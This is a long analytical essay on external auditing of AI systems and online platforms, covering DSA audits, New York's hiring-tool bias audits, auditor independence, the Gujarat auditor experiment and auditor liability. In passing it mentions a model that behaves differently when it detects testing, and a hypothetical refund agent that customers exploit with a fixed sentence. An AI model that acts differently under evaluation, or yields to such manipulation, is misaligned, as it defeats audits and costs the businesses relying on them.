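In the first round of DSA audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, all connected with Commission investigations. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte had advised auditors not to give conclusions in many such cases because the Commission might have important evidence they hadn't seen. Albert (2025) says in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that auditors may also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

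EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access doesn't explain these gaps. The possibility that someone else knows more is a weak reason for reaching no conclusion, because it applies to almost any audit. An auditor could at least report the tests it performed and what they showed.

FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), reached conclusions on duties under investigation. It found, for example, that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender system affected systemic risks. X also told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never gave FTI access to it. X declined to follow the recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and legal uncertainty, and this was enough to meet its duty to respond. It replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

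### What the Commission did

By January 2026, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. Three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a €120 million fine against X in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. It is unclear how much the audits contributed to any of this.

The Commission has seldom directly contradicted an auditor who found a platform compliant, partly because auditors gave no conclusion on matters it was investigating. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and contest moderation decisions, and that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok restricted researchers' access to data. EY had given no conclusion on the main provisions involved for Facebook, and KPMG had given none on researchers' access at TikTok. The European Commission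 (2026) announced another preliminary finding against TikTok in November 2026.

Stripchat's case is closer to a direct conflict between auditor and regulator. The Commission had been investigating how Stripchat protects minors since May 2025, yet Stripchat's auditor gave it the only fully positive opinion of the second round. The auditor may turn out to be right, since an investigation does not establish a violation.

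A court case provided a clearer test of Facebook's audit. Facebook let users choose a feed that didn't rely on profiling, but the setting was lost when they closed and reopened the app. Anyone who tried this could have found the fault, yet Holznagel noted that EY never mentioned it as a problem. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve the choice for Dutch users.

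Some platforms avoided scrutiny by not publishing an audit report. The online marketplace Temu, for example, had not published one by December 2025. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Temu did too little to keep illegal products off its site (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York took almost the opposite approach and told auditors exactly what to calculate. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city.

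The main figure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, it is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For a tool that scores them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool chooses whom to interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
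| White women | 900 | 342 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black men | 300 | 102 | 34% | 0.85 |
| Black women | 250 | 70 | 28% | 0.70 |

The law also requires separate ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity. Here women as a whole have a ratio of 0.93 and Black applicants 0.80, so both would pass the four-fifths rule. The tool selects Black women much less often than white men, but this shows up only in the ratios for combined groups.

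Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratios, which makes these criteria far more reliable than the DSA's. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The ratios don't show whether the tool rejects qualified people, and the law doesn't require ratios for age or disability. The ratios are also unstable for small groups. If 25 Black women had applied and the tool had selected 7, selecting 3 more would have raised their ratio from 0.70 to 1.00.

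### Compliance and enforcement in New York

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used such a tool, but 6% if 300 did. The high ratios are also hard to interpret, because an employer that gets a bad result could stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it.

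Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors also struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that sell the tools. An auditor needs applicants' sex and race to calculate the ratios, and employers don't always have this information.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, which found that the department had received only two complaints in two years. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, and three-quarters didn't reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

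Those 17 are not proven violations, but the gap is too large for a few borderline judgements to explain. Rejected applicants rarely know that software assessed them, especially if the employer never posted a notice, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying.

### What this means for general-purpose AI

In these cases, auditors given open-ended duties mostly examined procedures and accepted the client's definitions. When the law specified a precise formula, auditors could calculate it, but it left out much of what applicants care about. Nobody could calculate the compliance rate when employers decided for themselves whether the law applied. All of these problems could also arise with general-purpose AI, whatever the technology.

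The cases are weaker evidence about the technical side of auditing general-purpose models. A recommender system ranks existing posts and a hiring tool produces a score or a shortlist, while a general-purpose model can write almost anything and may act through tools. Neither law required auditors to test for dangerous capabilities or to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Both regimes also lacked a comparison group, so nobody knows whether the audits made platforms safer or hiring fairer. The DSA regime has had only three rounds of audits, and better criteria could improve it.

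The first audit of ChatGPT will be a more direct test, and its report should be due around December 2027. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Under the audit rules, the first audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of the start of that period.

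ChatGPT's auditor could again confirm that a risk assessment exists and check 25 items. Alternatively, OpenAI could commit to a measurable limit, such as giving a wrong date or polling place in at most 1 in 1,000 answers to voters' questions. The auditor could then test the claim on a random sample of answers, as with the refund agent's decisions.

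## Who may audit, who pays and who checks the auditor

OpenAI will choose and pay the firm that audits ChatGPT, just as the retailer would choose and pay the auditor of its refund agent. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client. Accountants try to limit this conflict of interest with rules on independence, qualifications and supervision, but AI auditors have so far adopted only some of these rules.

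### Independence in fact and in appearance

The accountants' international code of ethics distinguishes two kinds of independence. Auditors are independent in fact if nothing improperly influences their judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would conclude that nothing did. An auditor who owned shares in the retailer might still judge the refund agent honestly, but the insurer could not tell whether they had.

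Suppose one firm advises the retailer on the agent's controls, tests the agent and then certifies it. The retailer pays the firm $400,000 a year for advice and $60,000 for the certificate. If the firm refuses the certificate, it risks losing both fees, a total of $460,000. The accountants' code normally requires a firm to stop auditing a listed client that has provided more than 15% of the firm's total fees for five years running. The retailer's fees would never reach that share at a large firm, but the partner who manages the account might still depend on them.

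The firm would also be reviewing its own work. If its advisers designed the $200 payment limit without considering that a customer might claim $190 five times, its testers may well miss this too. If they do notice, they have to report a colleague's mistake.

After several years of working with the retailer's data team, the auditors may become familiar enough with it to accept explanations that they would have checked in the first year. The retailer can also apply pressure, for example by demanding the certificate before a product launch or threatening to hire a rival. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes a developer that disputes a serious finding or pushes to narrow the audit's scope.

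Using separate teams for advice and certification would reduce the risks of self-review and familiarity, but the firm would still want both fees. Some rules therefore ban firms from doing both. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the year before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the year after. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and no firm can audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and standard contract terms so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor.

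None of these rules changes who pays for the audit itself. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) calls an examination "second-party" if the examiner has a contract with the client, and "third-party" only if there is no such contract. By that definition, most of what companies call third-party auditing is second-party, though the paper acknowledges that the line is often blurred.

### The Gujarat experiment

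The best evidence on what happens when clients stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that looked strict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and recertification every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

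But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. This suggested that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

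- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

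Near the end of the second year, the engineers also remeasured a sample of plants in the old system, which the auditors there didn't expect. The auditors had reported airborne particles over the legal limit at 7% of plants, but the engineers found them over the limit at 59%. The auditors had reported levels just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) at 73% of plants, while the engineers found such levels at only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings in the old system were false passes.

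The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that worked in both systems at once reported more violations in the new one, so better firms don't explain the reduction.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. The average reduction depends partly on a few plants with very high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to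 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. The state later required random assignment and double-checking, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show which of them worked. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonus separately. They also warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors.

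### Applying the result to AI

A similar system could work quite well for the refund agent. Suppose an auditor grades 20,000 decisions and finds 14 breaches, which is too many to support the retailer's limit, but reports only 7. If a second firm regraded a random 4,000 of those decisions, it would have about a 79% chance of drawing at least one of the 7 unreported breaches. An auditor who knew this would have a good reason to report all 14.

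The engineers who rechecked auditors' readings in Gujarat used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between the readings was strong evidence of a false report. An auditor's conclusion that a frontier model couldn't help anyone build a weapon would be much harder to recheck, because two honest evaluators of an AI model can get different results by writing different tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

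Better incentives also can't make up for missing knowledge. Gujarat's auditors mostly knew how to measure pollution but had reasons not to. An AI auditor may try hard and still miss a failure because nobody has worked out how to test for it.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and if only three firms were competent to audit them, random assignment would do little to stop auditors and developers from getting to know each other. Each auditor would also need months to learn how a developer works. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

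The plants cleaned up because a regulator with the power to close them read the reports. If nobody can penalise an AI developer for bad audit results, more honest auditors may not make its systems any safer. The experiment is therefore good evidence for changing how auditors are chosen and paid where someone can check their findings and act on them, but weaker evidence elsewhere.

### Competence and accreditation

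An independent auditor may not know how to test an AI system. Groves and colleagues, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 people who work in or know the field. Most agreed that the work takes technical skill, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. One said the field needs people who can turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Hardly anyone is expert in all three, so the interviewees preferred teams of specialists to generalists.

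They agreed much less about what an AI auditor does. Some from financial services wanted to reserve the word "audit" for work with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as a convenient label with clients. They also disagreed about who should certify auditors, and some doubted that certification would make audits more consistent.

These disagreements make it risky to set a single exam now, because people could pass by learning methods that turn out not to work. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks that people can combine. An auditor of hospital software and an auditor of social media could then share some training and specialise in the rest.

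Several bodies already recognise people or firms that do related work:

| Who gives recognition | Who receives it | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States | Firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Procedures, staff competence and impartiality, partly by watching the firm at work |
| US state accountancy boards | Accountants who sign SOC 2 reports | Education, experience and a general accountancy exam |
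| ISACA, an association of IT auditors | Individuals who already hold an audit qualification | An exam on auditing AI, introduced in 2025 |

These credentials are useful, but none shows that the holder can measure a breach rate of 1 in 1,000. A firm could have an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 practice and not know how to correct for an unreliable AI grader. The insurer would do better to ask who designed the sample and what similar work they had done.

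The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out the British government's plan to create an AI assurance profession. The government planned to convene interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support certification or registration. The roadmap counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, and forecast that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. Independent auditors are a small part of this market. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate of about 80 specialised AI assurance companies.

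The Starmer government published the roadmap in September 2025 and left office in 2026. There is little public evidence of progress since. A voluntary code also wouldn't stop an unqualified firm from selling audits.

### Current arrangements in the United States

Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the Accord calls for each company to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work. An independent board committee should receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The Accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

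Desai points out that it doesn't say who is qualified to do the audits, what "independent" means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could satisfy it with a year's work by a large team or a few weeks' work by a firm that helped design the controls.

The deadlines the White House announced in December don't fill these gaps. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor could then have to assess its own monitoring as one of the controls. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, so an auditor could start work before the criteria exist. As Stan notes, no deadline applies to the audit itself.

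Illinois goes further. Its law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year, starting in 2028. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, offered input on the bill's wording. Its *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the law has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results, but mentions no minimum qualifications for auditors and no detailed test of their independence.

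California and Virginia have started with the auditors instead:

| Arrangement | What it does | Auditor qualifications | Auditor independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Not defined | Required but not defined |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers need a yearly audit from 2028 | None mentioned by Transparency Coalition | Required; no further test mentioned by Transparency Coalition |
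| California AB 1405 | Nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without joining a state register | Registration | No test mentioned by Transparency Coalition |
| California SB 813 | A state agency convenes working groups to write standards for auditors | Left to the working groups | Left to the working groups |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission studies how to license auditors | Possible bill in early 2027 | Possible bill in early 2027 |

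A register lets buyers see which audit firms are in the market, and the state could remove a firm that misbehaves. But registration alone doesn't show that a firm is competent, and buyers may mistake it for official approval.

### Proposals for overseeing auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. An inspector can read an auditor's working papers and find details that the public report may not reveal, such as a confident conclusion that rests on 25 items. But inspectors can't be more independent than the people who appoint them, which is one reason the recent fall in the PCAOB's deficiency rates is hard to interpret.

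Licensing private verifiers, as Virginia is considering, would cost the state less because legislators wouldn't have to write detailed technical rules or employ many experts. The threat of losing a licence should also discourage careless work. But Gujarat's auditors passed many dirty plants even though they were certified, rotated and subject to decertification. Developers who can choose among licensed verifiers have a reason to pick the most lenient one, which gives verifiers a reason to become known for leniency.

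Government auditors wouldn't need to please a client. They could also have access to classified information about threats and legal powers to demand documents. The main difficulty is hiring staff, since AI developers can usually pay experts far more than a government can. Governments also have conflicts of interest, because they buy AI systems and want their national companies to succeed. Public inspectors don't always do better than private ones, either. Gujarat's High Court brought in private auditors because people thought government inspections had failed.

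Under a pooled-fee system, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the auditors and pay them from it. This deals with the fee problem most directly, and evidence from Gujarat suggests it can work as part of a package of reforms. However, if six companies supply all the money, they may gain influence over the body that spends it. Developers would also have to reveal their most valuable secrets to a firm they didn't choose, so the contracts would need strong protection against leaks.

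All four proposals would compete for the same small group of experts. Rechecking a sample of finished audits takes fewer experts than repeating every audit, and it would improve any of the four proposals. It is therefore a sensible place to start, at least for claims that a second team can check, such as the retailer's.

Many of the people calling for rules would profit from them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and recommends minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews for auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems.

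Their arguments may still be right, and careful auditors do have higher costs. But strict entry rules could also keep out small technical groups that know more about AI than the established firms. Legislators should look more closely at rules that established firms already meet, such as existing accreditations, than at rules that would cost those firms money, such as a ban on selling advice to the companies they audit.

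## When the auditor is liable

An auditor who might have to pay for a careless report has a reason to do the work properly, even when the client would prefer a favourable report. That reason is weaker when claims against the auditor are harder to bring. Whether someone can bring a claim depends on who relied on the report, what the auditor did wrong and whether the mistake caused the claimant's loss.

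People who lose money because of the refund agent might also sue the developer of the underlying model. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, and a software update can create the defect. But the directive doesn't make auditors liable, and it covers only injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so a customer who was only refused a refund would have to rely on other law.

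The retailer, as deployer, is responsible to its customers under its contracts and consumer law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A claim against the auditor is different because the auditor didn't make the refund decisions. The person suing has to show that the auditor's report was wrong because of carelessness and that they lost money by relying on it.

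### Clients and outsiders

The retailer's position is the simplest because it has a contract with the auditor. In English law, professionals owe their clients the skill and care appropriate to their profession, and a careless auditor can be liable to the client for both breach of contract and negligence. The duty is to work carefully, so a wrong conclusion doesn't by itself make the auditor liable. The contract also limits the work, so if the retailer paid only for an examination of refund decisions, it can't complain that the auditor missed a data leak.

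The insurer may have no contract with the auditor. The leading American case on such outsiders is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth about $1.07 million. Stern was insolvent, and its books included about $700,000 of invented sales. The auditors supplied 32 numbered copies of the balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. Nobody told the auditors about Ultramares, which lent Stern money after seeing a copy. After Stern went bankrupt, a jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000.

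The court agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but held that the auditors had owed Ultramares no duty to be careful. Otherwise, Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote, a single blunder might expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Cardozo contrasted this with an earlier case in which public weighers had overstated the weight of a shipment of beans. The buyer could sue them because they had issued their certificate so that the buyer would know what to pay. Auditors remain liable to lenders for fraud, which includes certifying accounts without genuinely believing the audit was adequate. The court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

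In England the main authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, took the company over, and then sued Fidelity's auditors for negligence. The judges held that the law requires company audits so that shareholders can supervise the directors, not so that anyone can decide whether to buy shares. The auditors therefore owed Caparo no duty as a buyer, even though it already held some shares.

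Lord Bridge said that an outsider can sue only if the auditor knew that the report would reach them, individually or as a member of an identifiable class, for a particular kind of transaction, and that they would very probably rely on it. He approved an earlier opinion by Lord Justice Denning about a man who had invested £2,000 in a company after its accountants showed him misleading accounts. Denning would have made the accountants liable for the £2,000, but not for another £200 that the man put in two months later.

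An English court would therefore probably let the insurer sue if the auditor knew the insurer would use the report to price this year's cover. If the insurer reused the report for next year's renewal without telling the auditor, the insurer's loss would look more like the extra £200.

American states differ on who may sue an auditor for negligence. New York lets an outsider sue if the auditor knew that they would rely on the report for a particular purpose and had some dealings with them that showed this knowledge. Most states follow the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, which extends the duty to a limited group that the auditor knows the client intends to give the report to. Courts in a few states, such as Wisconsin and Mississippi, have allowed claims by anyone whose reliance the auditor should have foreseen.

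| Rule | Insurer that discussed the audit with the auditor | Another insurer to which the retailer later shows the report | Customer who reads "independently audited" on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Can sue | Probably can't | Can't |
| Restatement | Can sue | Can sue if the auditor knew the retailer would show the report to insurers | Probably can't |
| Foreseeable reliance | Can sue | Can sue | Possibly |

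The Berkman Klein Center's *B. Economic Harm* reprints a Massachusetts ruling that rejects the foreseeability rule, partly because the client supplies the information and decides who sees the report. That reason is weaker for an AI auditor who draws the sample directly from the logs and publishes the conclusion.

### The breast implant litigation

These limits mainly concern financial loss. Courts are generally more willing to find a duty of care when carelessness causes physical injury, which matters for audits of AI in cars and hospitals. The closest precedent for product certification is the litigation against TÜV Rheinland, which certified the fraudulent breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

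TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system and, in 2004, the design file for its silicone implants. It inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The certifier maintained that it was required to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

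Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not comply. It also held that certification was meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when they could claim damages.

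Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. But in 2020 it held in another case that a certifier could in principle be liable for failing to protect patients, and sent that case back to a lower court.

French courts also disagreed with one another. A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court ordered a retrial in 2018. In February 2021 another appeal court, in Aix-en-Provence, ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

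PIP's purchasing records held the most important evidence. In 2004 the company made about 20,000 implants of a type that required a particular approved gel, but bought none of that gel. PIP had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the database, but hadn't added fake purchases of the approved gel. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) reasoned that the mismatch warranted surprise inspections, which would have exposed the fraud.

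TÜV Rheinland replied that it had to make such a comparison only if something had already aroused suspicion. It also argued that the comparison was difficult, because auditors would have had to pick out one material from many orders and allow for existing stocks. That objection has some force, since the auditors might not have discovered that anything was wrong without the comparison. But they had inspected the purchasing department, and some had told investigators that checking raw material supplies was one of the first steps in an audit. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland was at fault.

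The Cour de cassation nevertheless overturned the award of damages and sent the case to Lyon for a new decision on them. The appeal court in Aix had held TÜV Rheinland liable for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. A Paris court had held the company liable from September 2006, which excluded several hundred of about 2,500 women, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

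TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts found the company to be a victim of PIP's fraud. That finding doesn't settle whether the company was careless, because a careful auditor might have caught the fraud sooner. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that the Cour de cassation accepted again in 2024 that a certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

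For the refund agent, the equivalent might be an invoice from the model provider. Suppose the retailer says the agent used the same model throughout March, but the invoice, which the auditor has on file, shows no use of that model after 10 March. The auditor had no reason to suspect fraud at the start, but a court could reasonably expect the auditor to ask which model made the decisions after that date.

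### Proving that an AI audit was negligent

Suppose the auditor concludes in April that at most 1 in 1,000 of the agent's March decisions breached the refund policy. In June, customers discover a sentence that always gets them a $190 refund, and 5,000 of them use it. The insurer pays out $950,000 and sues the auditor.

The loss doesn't by itself show that the auditor was careless. The auditor's conclusion covered only March, and even for that month it allowed for up to 1,000 breaches. A careful auditor could also have been unlucky, because if the agent's real breach rate in March was 0.12%, slightly over the limit, a random sample of 2,995 decisions would still have had about a 3% chance of containing no breaches. Cardozo also warned that after a collapse it is easy to be suspicious of things that looked innocent at the time.

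Testing only 300 decisions would have been much stronger evidence of the auditor's negligence. An agent with a breach rate of 0.5%, five times the limit, would have a 22% chance of passing such a test without a breach, but almost no chance of passing a test of 2,995. A court could see that the sample was too small for the claim without settling any difficult question about AI.

An unsuitable grader could be just as damaging. Suppose the auditor used a language model to grade 2,995 decisions and it flagged none of them, but nobody had checked how many breaches it could catch. If it caught only 30%, the result would support an upper limit on the breach rate of about 0.33%, not 0.1%. Carelessness may be harder to prove here because AI audits have few agreed standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology observes that there is little agreement about the key risks of AI systems and how they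 might arise, so expert witnesses could honestly disagree about what a careful auditor would have tested.

An ignored warning can make even a large sample inadequate. In *Ultramares*, the auditors said they had checked about 200 invoices, but did not say that these included any of the 17 behind the invented sales. The court accepted that sampling was probably enough for ordinary entries. It was not enough for the invented sales, which an employee had added to the ledger by hand and which had no support in the other books. Similarly, if one of the retailer's staff had told the auditor in March that a strange sentence was producing refunds, 20,000 clean decisions would not excuse the auditor's failure to test that sentence.

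Finally, the auditor might have overstated the conclusion, for example by writing that the agent "resists fraud" after grading only ordinary requests. Stating something as a fact without checking it is riskier still. The *Ultramares* auditors certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the books, and the court held that such a statement, if false, could be deceit even if they believed it. An AI auditor who writes "we tested the version in use" without checking the version could face a similar claim.

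Because the agent's outputs vary, the insurer can't prove much by rerunning the old tests and finding a breach. Experts would need the original outputs, the grades and a record of the system's configuration. If the auditor has kept these, either side can use them to show whether the work was careful.

### Whether carelessness caused the loss

Even if the auditor tested only 300 decisions, the insurer could lose its case. Nobody had used the sentence in March, so grading 2,995 or even 100,000 decisions from that month wouldn't have revealed it. The auditor was careless, but that made no difference to this loss. The insurer would have a better case if the auditor had promised to test for fraud and then skipped those tests.

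The auditor could also argue that the insurer would have covered the agent anyway. Suppose the insurer charged a premium of $300,000 and would have charged $500,000 if it had known the true breach rate. The auditor would say the mistake cost the insurer $200,000 in lost premium, not $950,000 in claims. The insurer would reply that it would have refused cover. Its past decisions about similar retailers might show whether that is true.

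Timing also matters, as it did for TÜV Rheinland. If the auditor ignored a warning on 20 June, the insurer can't blame that lapse for refunds paid on 10 June. If the retailer updated the agent in May, the auditor will argue that the update introduced the vulnerability.

### Whether liability improves audits

The case for liability assumes that auditors can reduce mistakes by taking more care. This is true of mistakes with sample sizes, graders and warnings, but less so of failures to detect dangerous capabilities that nobody knows how to test for. Liability for those failures would punish auditors for bad luck or make them refuse the work.

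Another argument for liability is that auditors take too little care without it, because they bear the cost of extra tests while most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay them. Pollution auditors in Gujarat even falsified readings, but the problem shrank when researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, without any lawsuits. Liability is therefore one of several possible remedies.

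Courts must also be able to tell careful audits from careless ones. They could do this fairly well for the refund agent, because the claim is a number and the necessary sample size is easy to calculate. If an auditor concludes that a frontier model is safe to release, judges might wrongly infer from a bad outcome that the audit was careless.

Finally, victims have to sue often enough to change auditors' behaviour. Suppose that grading 300 decisions rather than 2,995 saves the auditor $13,500 but raises the chance of a $1 million loss to the insurer by 5 percentage points. The extra grading is worthwhile, because it prevents an expected loss of $50,000. But an auditor who cared only about money would do it only if the chance of having to pay for such a loss was at least 27%. Customers who each lose $40 will rarely sue, and in most states they probably couldn't. Liability is much more likely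 to change auditors' behaviour when a large insurer or lender relies on the report.

Auditors may respond to this threat by becoming more defensive instead of more careful. They could narrow the conclusion, add pages of qualifications or decline to conclude, as some auditors did under the Digital Services Act. A narrower conclusion is an improvement if the evidence never supported the wider one. But if the auditor has good evidence and still withholds the conclusion, the insurer is worse off.

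Auditors can also disclaim responsibility. In one earlier case the House of Lords discussed, a bank gave a favourable credit reference "without responsibility" and the disclaimer protected it. In another, surveyors had carelessly valued houses for mortgage lenders, and a statute on unfair contract terms prevented them from relying on a disclaimer against the buyers. An auditor's disclaimer would probably be more effective against an insurer, which can negotiate, than against a consumer. The insurer can best protect itself by refusing to rely on the report until the auditor accepts responsibility to it in writing.

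Some AI audit firms are small. If a firm has $500,000 and no liability insurance, a potential $20 million claim deters it no more than a $1 million one, since either would bankrupt it. In both cases, the victims would go mostly unpaid.

Larger firms may leave the market. If an audit earns $60,000 but carries a 1% chance of a $10 million claim, the expected cost of claims is $100,000, so a firm should expect to lose money at that price. Higher fees could solve this, unless clients then choose to go without an audit. Withdrawal is a more serious danger for frontier AI, where very few firms could replace one that left.

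### Caps, shared liability and safe harbours

Legislators can reduce these side effects by limiting what auditors pay. Suppose the auditor knew that a lender would rely on the report, and the lender loses $2 million when the retailer goes bankrupt. A court finds the retailer 75% to blame for deleting logs and the auditor 25% to blame for ignoring obvious gaps in them.

| Rule | Auditor pays | Lender's remaining loss |
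|---|---|---|
| Full liability for the whole loss | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Cap at ten times the $60,000 fee | $600,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Proportionate liability | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Safe harbour, if the auditor met its conditions | $0 | $2,000,000 |

A cap on liability makes the auditor's largest possible loss predictable, which helps keep firms in the market. Germany, for example, caps liability for ordinary negligence in auditing a listed company's accounts at €16 million. But an auditor has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond the cap, so a low cap could encourage careless work on the most important systems.

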